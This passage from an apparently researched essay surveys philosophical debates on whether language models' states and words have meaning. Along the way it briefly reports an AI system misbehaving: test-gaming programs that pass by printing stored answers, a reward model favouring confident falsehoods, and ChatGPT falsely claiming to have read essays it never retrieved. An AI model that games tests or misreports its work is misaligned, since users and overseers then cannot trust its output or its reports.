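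This seems to favour the ICML paper, but the same reasoning applies to more than beliefs. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a common form of post-training in which the raters' choices train a second network, called a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the raters. Suppose the reward model has learned to reward a confident tone, and gives a high score to a confident answer that is false and that no rater believes. The table shows what the answer matches in three cases that all end in a reward.

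| What the answer might match | The raters are right | The raters share a false belief | The reward model prefers a confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Yes | No | No |
| What the raters believe | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the reward model scores highly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If tuned states represent whatever accounts for every reward, they represent the scores of another network, not the world or human beliefs. This is the distality problem again, because facts affect people's beliefs, which affect their choices, which affect the scores, and we have to decide which of these the states represent. Anyone who says they represent beliefs needs a reason to trace the chain back from scores to beliefs that isn't also a reason to continue back to the facts.

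The leading theories of function don't clearly show that training makes a model's states about the world. In Neander's theory, the state RED represents red objects because responding to light was only a means of responding to them. But in a network's training history, the score is what mattered. Shea prefers the condition that explains success most directly, which is again the score. The developers do use the score to get at the facts, but that is a point about their purposes.

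The example also assumes that tuning changes a state about bats, which it may not. The pre-training text probably included writing by zoologists who said that bats can see, along with many people's repetitions of the myth. Tuning may leave a state that tracks the zoologists' account unchanged, and only strengthen the link between the question and the popular answer. Researchers could look for such a state by asking the same model to write an entry for a zoology textbook, then editing its activations to see which answers change.

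*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that nothing guarantees a representational relation between the model and the world, because people can alter both the texts and the ratings as they please. This is true, but no theory of content offers such a guarantee. A parent could teach a child that cats are called "dogs", but that possibility doesn't affect what the words of properly taught children mean. On the historical theories, content depends on what actually happened in training. In the bat example, the facts made no difference to the ratings. But if the raters look up the name of a mayor before they choose, then a change of mayor changes which answer they reward, and the facts at least partly explain the ratings.

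### Can the developers' purposes settle it?

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* suggests ignoring the training history. An AI system is an artefact, so its function depends on what people design, deploy or use it to do. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function even if its developers trained it on something else, so the answer about bats is a failure.

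No developer planned the individual patterns of activations, so it isn't obvious how these patterns could get functions in this way. According to the paper, a part has the function of doing whatever it does to help the whole serve its purpose. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans wanted durable concrete and knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function. Similarly, a pattern of activations has the function of carrying information about bats if that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions about them.

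This fits the way researchers work. They usually want to know why a model fails at the job people now give it, and its training history is only indirectly relevant. But the functions come from people, so the content they support looks like the derived content of a fuel gauge. That content could also vary with the model's use. If one company deploys a model to answer questions about animals, and another deploys an identical copy to write convincing folklore, the same pattern of activations might misrepresent bats in the first copy and function correctly in the second. Some people will accept this, as they accept that the same metal rod can be a lever in one machine and an axle in another. But Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted content that doesn't depend on anybody else's interpretation, and this account doesn't provide it.

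### Answers that a computer can check

Developers also train models on tasks where no person's opinion decides the reward. For example, a model writes a program, a computer runs it on a set of tests, and training reinforces whatever led to a program that passed. If every programmer wrongly believed that a certain command sorts a list from smallest to largest, programs that relied on this belief would still fail, so the objection from human beliefs doesn't apply to this kind of training.

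There is still a gap between what the tests check and what the developers want. Suppose the only tests for a sorting program are three particular lists. A program that recognises these lists and prints stored answers will pass, although it can't sort any other list. If training rewards many programs like this, the model's states that produce them have the function of tracking what the tests accept, not whether a program sorts. More varied tests narrow the gap because they are harder to pass without sorting.

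Proofs leave less room for this. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules, so apart from bugs, a proof passes exactly when it is valid. But somebody may still translate a theorem into the checker's language incorrectly, and the model may then prove a true statement other than the one the mathematician meant.

Training on programs and proofs whose results are checked gives the best case so far for states whose functions concern something other than people's words and opinions. A running program is a real event with real results, and whether one formula follows from others doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But the range of subjects is narrow, since neither kind of training checks anything about bats, Madrid or the weather. It might give a model a state that represents whether a list is in order, while leaving its states about animals as doubtful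 as before.

### What extra tasks preserve

Training a network on a new task, even one that concerns only brackets or lists, may make it keep distinctions that it could lose if it were trained only to predict ordinary text. Dalla Riva's work builds on studies of the evolution of perception, which found that selection for a single task tends to favour perceptual systems that ignore real differences. Selection for many tasks at once tends to preserve those differences, because a difference that is useless for one task is often needed for another.

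Dalla Riva derives how much of a new task is enough. Let s₀ measure how strongly the original training separates two states of the world, s₁ how strongly the new task separates them, and ε the separation needed for a network to keep them apart. If s₀ is below ε and s₁ is above it, the new task has to make up more than this share of the training:

(ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

For example, if s₀ = 0.01, s₁ = 0.21 and ε = 0.05, the new task has to make up more than a fifth of the training.

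Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small language models and code in Lisp, a programming language with many brackets. In one experiment, some of the training code ended with a token that showed whether its brackets balanced. As the share of such code rose from none to all, the loss in predicting this token on new code fell from 25.6 to 0.19. This is not very surprising, since the extra training contained the answers.

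The other experiment avoided that problem by not labelling code as balanced or unbalanced. Dalla Riva varied how much of the training code kept its brackets and measured how much better the model predicted correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training, the difference was −0.002, so the model didn't distinguish them. With brackets in a tenth of the code it was 0.46, and with brackets in all of it, 0.78. When a simulated population of models reproduced according to their scores on this test, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations.

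These experiments show that training can produce sensitivity to a property that nobody labelled, and that choosing among whole models can favour the training that produces it. The result depends closely on the tasks. Models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and the undeciphered Voynich manuscript worse still. Balanced brackets are a property of text, so the experiments can't show whether extra tasks make states about anything outside text, even though the theorem applies to any task, including one that involves moving objects.

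### Robots

Adding a camera or a body is not enough to make a model's states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have functions concerning the things in the pictures. A language model also gains no new content when developers connect it to a robot that uses separate software to carry out the model's instructions.

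They see more promise in models that also learn from a robot's own movements, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. They think training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that change the world in a certain way.

How far this answers the objection depends on what the training scores. A robot trained only to copy recorded movements succeeds when it moves as the human demonstrator did, so the demonstrator is in the same position as the raters. Suppose every demonstrator picks up a certain kind of steel cup with great care, wrongly believing it to be fragile. Training will reward the robot for doing the same. Keeping only the recordings in which the cup reached the shelf would make training depend partly on real outcomes, but it wouldn't correct this mistake, because careful handling works for steel cups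 too.

If training instead rewards the robot when the cup ends up on the shelf, a state that is wrong about the cup's position will usually make the robot miss, whatever anyone believes. Training keeps the state that guides the hand because it matched the cup's position. This case is very similar to that of the frog and the fly, and it would be hard to grant content to the frog's state but deny it to the robot's. A camera that checks whether the cup is on the shelf could be fooled, as a sorting program's tests could, but only rarely unless the cup is in roughly the right place.

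A single network may learn from both robot trials and text. If the same state tracks the cup in front of the robot and is activated by the word "cup" in a written question, its history of guiding the robot's hand might help make it about cups in both settings. If the network uses separate states, success with real cups doesn't help make the word's state about cups. This explanation also doesn't cover words for things a robot can't pick up, such as "Madrid".

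## Can a chatbot's words have meaning even if its internal states do not?

A tourist who speaks no Hungarian reads a sentence aloud from a phrasebook, and the waiter brings tripe soup. The tourist didn't know what the words meant, but they had a meaning because Hungarian speakers had established it long before. Likewise, a chatbot's sentence that uses the word "Madrid" might be about Madrid regardless of what, if anything, the model's internal states represent.

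The tourist did contribute something, since they wanted to order food and believed the words were Hungarian. Philosophers disagree about how much a producer must contribute. They also distinguish what a *speaker* refers to from what the speaker's *words* refer to, and this dispute is mainly about the words.

### Kripke's chains

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name need not refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) adapt one of his examples in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a single sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts this news to a friend. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's text is still about Peano, so it is false. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's beliefs,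 his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and the text would be true.

On Kripke's picture, someone gives a person a name, and others pick it up and pass it on. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because it is the latest in a chain of uses that began with him. As Cappelen and Dever stress in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a speaker can be radically wrong about who the name refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this against the argument that a model's words can't refer because it receives only strings of symbols. They reply that the strings have histories. A model trained on the article Luke read gets "Peano" from the same source as he did, and neither needs to know the name's history for it to affect what the name refers to. A name can still refer to the same man after passing through a hundred garbled stories, whereas soft information weakens at every step.

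Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the right way, and Kripke thought that joining a chain required an intention. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not continued the old chain. Mandelkern and Linzen reject any requirement that speakers intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke's case refutes it. They take more seriously the requirement that speakers intend, perhaps only implicitly, to use a word as their community does. They leave open whether models can meet this requirement, but warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

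The last example is Izzy, an imagined man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen, to which he learns to reply. Most people would say that the word "Peano" in Izzy's messages refers to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he means something by his messages.

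In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. He draws on work about explaining why one thing is the case *rather than* another. The history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to some similar liquid on another planet, but it may not explain why the word refers to anything at all.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist tradition, which locates meaning in a speaker's mind rather than in links to the outside world. They accept the chain for a limited class of expressions but not as a general account of reference. Names suit the account well because somebody once named Peano, but it is hard to imagine anyone introducing "proved" or "incomplete" in a similar way. The account also covers words like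 "water" and "elm", but a sentence needs more than nouns. So even if a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, we still need a reason to think that its sentences about him have meaning.

### Joining a practice

Grindrod doubts that post-training can give a model's internal states content, but he thinks the model's words can still have meaning. He offers two arguments, each based on a theory of language rather than of the mind.

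Gareth Evans, the source of the first theory, had noticed a problem with Kripke's appeal to speakers' intentions. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and travellers who misunderstood it applied it to the island. They meant to use the name as others did, yet its reference changed. Evans suggested that a name belongs to a practice in which a body of information about its bearer circulates. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information. Consumers only draw on it, as everyone alive today does when using the name "Aristotle". (Millikan uses both terms differently.)

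Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Models have evidently stored the kind of information that circulates with names, since they can identify the three names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as those of a person, a place and an organisation. This seems a sensible middle position, because it lets models use Barbara's name while making them dependent on people who have met her. But Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs something else to settle which Barbara a sentence is about. He suggests that the rest of the conversation, including what comes later, might settle it.

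Grindrod's second argument applies Millikan's theory of function to words. People keep copying a word or a grammatical form because it coordinates speakers with hearers. If statements about the weather never gave hearers true beliefs, hearers would stop believing them and speakers would stop making them. A word's or form's function comes from this history, so a particular use can have that function even if nobody has anything in mind at the time. Unlike an ant that happens to trace the word "rain", a model is copying the word, and he thinks that training has made it sensitive to the reasons people used the word where they did.

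He denies this of a crude program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. That distinction is hard to defend for single words, since the crude program also prints "rain" because people kept using the word. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, draw a better distinction, starting with a photocopier. If a page blows into a faulty copier by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Similarly, a program that copies words at random from its training text produces words that refer. But they judge that if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be meaningless, because only luck put the words in that order.

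A program that swaps the names in real sentences might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model's new sentences similarly have derived meaning because the process that produces them is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They find new names harder to explain. They report that GPT-4, asked to rename a historical figure, wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was plainly Robespierre. GPT-4 can't have copied that name from anyone who used it for him.

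### Wheeler's appeal to design

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects Steffen Koch's argument that a chain of reference lets models inherit the reference of names from the posts they learn from. Wheeler replies that training uses the posts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone, much as somebody might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say.

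Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support, though its description of training is broadly right. The comparison with counting is also imperfect, because a count of "and" yields a number, while a model uses the words it was trained on where people would use them.

For Wheeler, a model's words refer because its makers designed it to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth, although it has no intentions, because its purpose is to state the temperature. When Wheeler's bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to him or to his son, who is also called Samuel, even if nobody at the bank has thought of either. On this view, the accidental network would state no truths.

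This explains why a false answer counts as a failure, but it explains less well why "Peano" refers to Peano. The bank's program has a record that links each "Samuel" to a customer, but no designer linked "Peano" to anybody. Wheeler says that models in effect treat names as detailed descriptions, which brings back Luke's problem. On that view, if most of what a model had absorbed about Peano were true of Gödel, its "Peano" should refer to Gödel. And if a company built a model only to write spy novels, "Madrid" in them would presumably still name Madrid, although nobody designed the model to tell the truth.

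### The argument that the words are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that neither history nor design is enough:

1. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages.
2. What settles which language a speaker is using, and which of a word's meanings applies, includes the speaker's intentions and beliefs.
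3. Language models don't have the necessary intentions or beliefs.
4. So their outputs have no meaning.

They support the second premise with an example in which a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she means a cricket bat. Most people would still say that Sita said something false. If so, her words meant what she had in mind and not what her audience reasonably took them to mean. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and which of the two Sita is speaking depends on what she intends.

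These intentions needn't be conscious or elaborate. A thought about the animal that leads Sita to say "bat" is enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that nothing comparable happens in a model, partly because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever bat is meant. But the vector is the same only until attention adjusts it to its context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. The third premise depends on a further question, whether a cluster is about animals or only about which words appear near "bat".

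Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But speakers of English\* would find the outputs intelligible. The case instead shows that a model's internal states don't determine which language its words belong to, and anyone who thinks words get their meaning through chains of use already accepts this.

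They argue that chatbots are useful because readers pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the answers. In doing so, readers give the answers an "ersatz" meaning and can often learn something true.

### Can words mean what nobody intended?

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: (1) chatbots' outputs are meaningful, (2) outputs are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions, and (3) chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Cappelen and Dever, in more recent work, reject the third and treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of human beings too.

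Their evidence is what happens when people misspeak. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" has said something meaningful but false, and would lose the point in a quiz. Or suppose a doctor texts "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake, having meant to send it to a child. A nurse who tests the patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

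On their account, a sound is the word "rats" if the speaker's brain selected that word from its store, even if the speaker wanted to select another. The stored item is that word because it traces back, through other speakers, to the occasion when somebody coined it. Sita's sentence was false because she selected the word for the animal, and they can explain this without appealing to her intention. They argue that models select words too. Training pushes some occurrences of "racket" towards "tennis" and "serve" and others towards "din" and "banging", until the model handles them as two different words.

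Words like "he" and "that" are harder, because their dictionary meaning doesn't determine whom or what they refer to. Many philosophers say the speaker's intention determines this. Stone and Stojnić say rules of language do, and cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it odd, apparently because the parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan. If they were simply looking for the most likely intention, they would take "her" to mean Thatcher and find nothing odd.

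The example is persuasive, but such rules don't always leave only one reading. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if she is retaliating and Stanley if she is joining in. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two sentences with the same wording. If a chatbot produces that wording, something has to determine which sentence it has produced. If the rest of the conversation doesn't, then how the model processed it must.

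The slips also don't fully support the conclusion. They show that a word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend on that occasion. But the quiz contestant and the doctor were both trying to say something in English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that meaning requires at least that intention. Stone and Stojnić reply that a chess program's outputs are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. That is a good reply if language is like chess in this respect, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

 

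Whether we think a chatbot's words have meaning affects how we describe its failures. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays that it had never retrieved, and when she grew suspicious it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." Stone and Stojnić say that this reply was false, and it could be false only if it meant something. If a chatbot's words have no meaning, the reply was a meaningless string that any English speaker would interpret as a falsehood. Both descriptions support the same complaint, but the first is simpler and doesn't imply that Guinzburg was pretending that the reply meant something.

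### Which positions fit together?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions in the debate by which semantic abilities people attribute to models. One is a grasp of how words relate, for example that buying a car is buying a vehicle. Another is reference, which might come from an internal model of the world or from outside causes such as chains of use.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference from an internal model of the world | Reference from outside causes |
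|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | No | No | No |
| Only relations between words | Yes | No | No |
| Internal model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chains of use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Søgaard puts Baggio and Murphy in the second row and Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth. The only outright conflict is between the claim that outside causes give reference to language models in general and the claim that they give it only to chatbots. This rules out four of the 16 ways to combine the four claims. Internal models and chains are compatible, and Søgaard suggests that colour words may depend more on internal models and proper names more on chains.

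A chatbot's words could therefore refer even if nothing inside it does. Søgaard's main objection is that causal chains are too permissive. A model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model, yet it would be absurd to say that it understood language. This is a strong objection to using causal chains as a test of understanding, which is Søgaard's topic. It is weaker against the claim that a chatbot's words refer, because the words on a photocopy refer even though the photocopier understands nothing.

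### Ants, a parrot and a chatbot

Suppose that ants crawling over sand trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a parrot has learned to repeat "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from its owner. Suppose also that a chatbot prints "Peano died 37 years before anyone walked on the moon", a true sentence that nobody has written before. Not all of these philosophers discuss parrots, so some entries in the table apply their conditions to a new case.

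| View | Ants | Parrot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | No meaning | Doubtful, since a parrot hardly belongs to the speech community | "Peano" refers if the model belongs to it |
| Baggio and Murphy | No meaning | Doubtful | The chain may cover the name, but not the whole sentence |
| Grindrod, using Evans | No meaning | No, since it has no information about Madrid | Yes, as a consumer |
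| Grindrod, using Millikan | No meaning | Probably not, since it repeats a sound regardless of its use | Yes |
| Lederman and Mahowald | No meaning | Yes, as a copy | Yes, by derived meaning |
| Wheeler | No meaning | Only if someone trained it to inform people | Yes, by design |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No meaning | Perhaps, as a copy | No, though readers supply one |
| Stone and Stojnić | No meaning | Doubtful, unless it selects words and not just sounds | Yes |

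The parrot is more useful than the ants for choosing between the views, because everyone agrees about the ants. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy keeps the meaning of the original, and a parrot that repeats its owner exactly seems to be copying too. Their view may then imply that the parrot's sentence has meaning and the chatbot's doesn't, even though the chatbot can answer questions about Peano and the parrot can't answer any about Madrid. They could reply that copying and speaking are different ways of producing meaningful words, and that the chatbot does neither. That reply is consistent, but it makes the chatbot's ability to combine words in new and sensible ways count against its words having meaning.

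### What meaningful words would show

If the chatbot's sentence about Peano is meaningful, it is literally true, and a reader can check it against the dates. That doesn't imply that the model believes or understands the sentence, or has any internal state about Peano.

A reader can still learn from a chatbot's sentence even if it is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the chatbot's answers wouldn't then count as testimony, because nobody would have told the reader anything. Although the answers look like English, the reader would learn from them much as a walker learns of a fire from smoke.

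Even if a chatbot's words have meaning, the question of who is answerable for them remains open. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks that models respond to the norms of conversation, for example by withdrawing a claim when challenged, but do not treat their claims as commitments for which they can be held to account. People can supply the missing commitment. When a user asks for a draft email, reads it, agrees with it and sends it, even a strict follower of Grice can say that the user meant something by those words.

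## Could meaning rest on something other than information about referents?

There is probably no such thing as an aphid-sized accordion, so nothing in a brain or a computer can carry information about one. But we easily understand the phrase, and we can infer that nobody could play such an accordion. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this and similar phrases against the octopus argument, which they think simply assumes that words get their meaning from their referents.

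### Relations among concepts

"Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, but it is hard to point to what they refer to. San Francisco has no king, but we can work out that its king would live in the Presidio if there were one. Even when a word has referents, they may not explain its meaning. We could recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or one that intelligent ants made from pheromones. These things are stamps roughly because somebody pays for them and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letter and delivery. Philosophers call this pattern of relations a conceptual role.

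On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters already has part of the concept of a stamp. Text is a good source of relations between concepts because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the relations among a language model's representations of concepts approximate those among people's concepts.

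This makes information about referents unnecessary for at least some meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say that only the relations among a network's internal states can show what it means, which would make its history irrelevant too. The accidental network, whose weights match a trained model's by chance, would therefore have the same concepts as the trained one. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They compare the octopus to a person who has only part of the concept of water because they don't know that water is H₂O.

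The main objection is that the same relations can fit many different worlds. Suppose a system had only these relations for trees: elms are trees, beeches are trees, and no elm is a beech. Swapping "elm" and "beech" throughout would change nothing, so these relations can't determine which state is about elms. Adding that beeches have smooth bark and elms have rough bark helps only if something already determines which state is about smoothness. SIUE's *Searle*, a teaching summary of an article by the philosopher John Searle, makes the general point that a single system of symbols has infinitely many possible interpretations.

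This objection may not apply to logical words. "And" has its usual meaning if we can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B", whatever A and B are about. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the theory suits such words best, because they, unlike "elm", don't refer to things in the world.

Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that connecting a few words to the world can help connect many others. In models trained only on text, the relations among colour words partly match those among the colours themselves. Given a few examples that connect words to real things, models can align the rest of their structure with the world. This is good evidence against the view that every word needs its own connection to the world. But the examples add information beyond the relations among words, so the evidence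 doesn't show that those relations are enough for meaning on their own.

Defenders of functions can also explain how we represent an aphid-sized accordion, which has never existed. States for "aphid", "size" and "accordion" could each have a function and combine by a rule, much as the bees' rule gives content to a dance at a new angle. "Justice" is harder for them to explain, because it isn't obvious what a state would have to match for us to use that concept successfully.

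Conceptual role theories have their own difficulty explaining error. If everything a system infers about bats is part of its concept of a bat, then a system that infers that bats are blind has a different concept from ours, rather than a false belief about the same animals. We could count only some inferences as part of the concept, but then we would need a way to choose them. A theory of functions offers one, since it distinguishes what a state does from what it is supposed to do.

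*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* objects that the roles concepts play in people's thinking depend on sensory experience and social norms. This shows that people and models acquire their concepts differently, which is compatible with the view that meaning consists in the resulting pattern of relations between concepts.

### Maps and likeness of structure

A map represents a country partly by its layout. Towns that are far apart on the ground are far apart on the paper. More generally, two sets of things have a structural correspondence if we can pair their members so that relations within one set mirror relations within the other.

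The relations needn't be of the same kind. Rats have "place cells", brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of the connection between two cells reflects how close their places are. In several models of navigation, rats use these connections to plan routes.

For a small example, suppose a network gives each of three Spanish cities a vector of two numbers:

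Madrid = (0, 0)  Barcelona = (5, 0)  Valencia = (2.5, 1.66)

The distance between the vectors for Madrid and Valencia is √(2.5² + 1.66²), or about 3.0. The other distances follow in the same way.

| Pair of cities | Distance between vectors | Distance on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid and Barcelona | 5.0 | About 500 km |
| Madrid and Valencia | 3.0 | About 300 km |
| Barcelona and Valencia | 3.0 | About 300 km |

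One unit between vectors corresponds to 100 kilometres, so the network seems to contain a map. But Valencia is about equally far from Madrid and Barcelona, so the distances match just as well if we swap those two. Adding Seville, which is much closer to Madrid, would rule out the swap, but the vectors would still match four villages laid out in the same pattern on a smaller scale.

If we may choose any relation, the problem gets worse. We could take three jars of jam and stipulate that two of them are "5 apart" and that the third is "3 apart" from each. The network would then be a map of the jars. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a concern of this kind in 1928. Similar structure is so easy to find that it can't, on its own, make anything a representation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that two models can share a structure while responding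 to different properties of the input.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that a structural correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it and this explains the system's success. He divides this into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. The colours of a brain's neurons might happen to match a pattern outside it, but the brain doesn't respond to those colours. Second, success must depend on how well the internal relations match the outside ones. Distances among a frog's patterns of brain activity might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

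Suppose our network uses its vectors to answer which of two cities is closer to Madrid. If we moved Seville's vector nearer to Madrid's than Valencia's is, and the network then answered "Seville", it would meet the first requirement. The second requirement is harder to test, because the vectors might match the real distances only because they reflect how often people mention the cities together.

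Williams suggests adjusting a model's activations in two ways, once to fit the geography more closely and once to fit the statistics of text. If fitting the geography improves performance more, that is evidence that the model uses the geography, and likewise for the statistics. What counts as good performance depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and went on writing "Warsaw". A model with only pre-training would succeed by answering "Warsaw", because its task is to predict what people write, but a model that developers had also trained for accuracy would fail if it gave that answer.

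Nobody has yet run the full comparison, but Williams discusses two experiments that come close. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector to their activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that these models are sensitive to some relations between vectors.

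Chen and colleagues had two models read the name of a city, then altered their activations. Pushing the activations away from the values that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. As Williams notes, these models had only pre-training, so the experiment should have scored the probability of their answers rather than their truth. The experiment also didn't test the rival explanation from text. So a model trained on text could represent the layout of Spain in this way, but we don't know that any does.

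This theory is partly compatible with theories based on functions, because Williams takes the standard of success from a system's history. In this he follows Shea, who accepts both structural correspondence and information as bases for representation. But Williams's theory does not require a prior correlation. A coffee stain that happened to have the shape of an island's coast would carry no natural information about the coast, but a sailor could still steer by it.

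### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, researchers at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it would say no, and the program would give the same answer. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

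Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or intentionality, and that the symbols have meaning only for the people who write and use the program.

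Searle's argument is about any program at all, including a language model, since a very patient person could do a network's arithmetic by hand.

Many critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in it doesn't. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole and Ned Block think the result would be more like two minds in one head. If somebody asked him in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast. This weakens the inference that nothing in the room understands Chinese because Searle doesn't, but it gives no reason to think that something does.

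Another reply puts the computer inside a robot. Searle answers that some of his incoming symbols might then come from a camera, and some of the symbols he sends out might move the robot's legs. He wouldn't know this, and he would understand no more than before. If he is right, causal links to the world don't add meaning. Fodor objects that the example rules out only links that run through a little man in the robot's head, and that other kinds of link might still add meaning.

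Defenders of functions can accept part of Searle's argument. On Millikan's theory, the accidental network's states have no content, even though it runs the same program as the trained one. So she agrees with Searle that running a program isn't enough, but they disagree about what else is needed. She can also deny that the man's ignorance bears on content, because a frog's state can represent food without the frog knowing that it does. Daniel Dennett similarly accuses Searle of confusing whether symbol manipulation can produce meaning with whether it can produce *awareness* of meaning.

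Searle separately argues that if "processing information" involves intentionality, computers don't do it, and if it doesn't, computers do it but so do stomachs and hurricanes. Like the puddle that carries information about rain, the hurricane is a problem only for those who base meaning on information alone. Theories of function require a history of use, which none of the hurricane's states has.

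Searle thinks intentionality depends on the causal powers of the brain rather than on running a program, much as photosynthesis depends on certain chemistry. He argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a computer simulation of a storm to drench us. He allows that Martians with different brains might have intentionality, and that people might one day build a machine with the necessary powers. But on his view, nothing a present chatbot does by running its program would be a reason to think it has those powers.

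The comparison with rain assumes what Searle needs to prove. A computer that simulates a calculation does get the answer, and the dispute is over whether meaning is more like rain or like arithmetic. Searle also doesn't say which powers of the brain matter. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells one by one with chips that respond to their neighbours in the same way. The person would go on speaking as before, but on Searle's view their words would at some point stop meaning anything, with no outward sign of when.

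### Theories that start from consciousness

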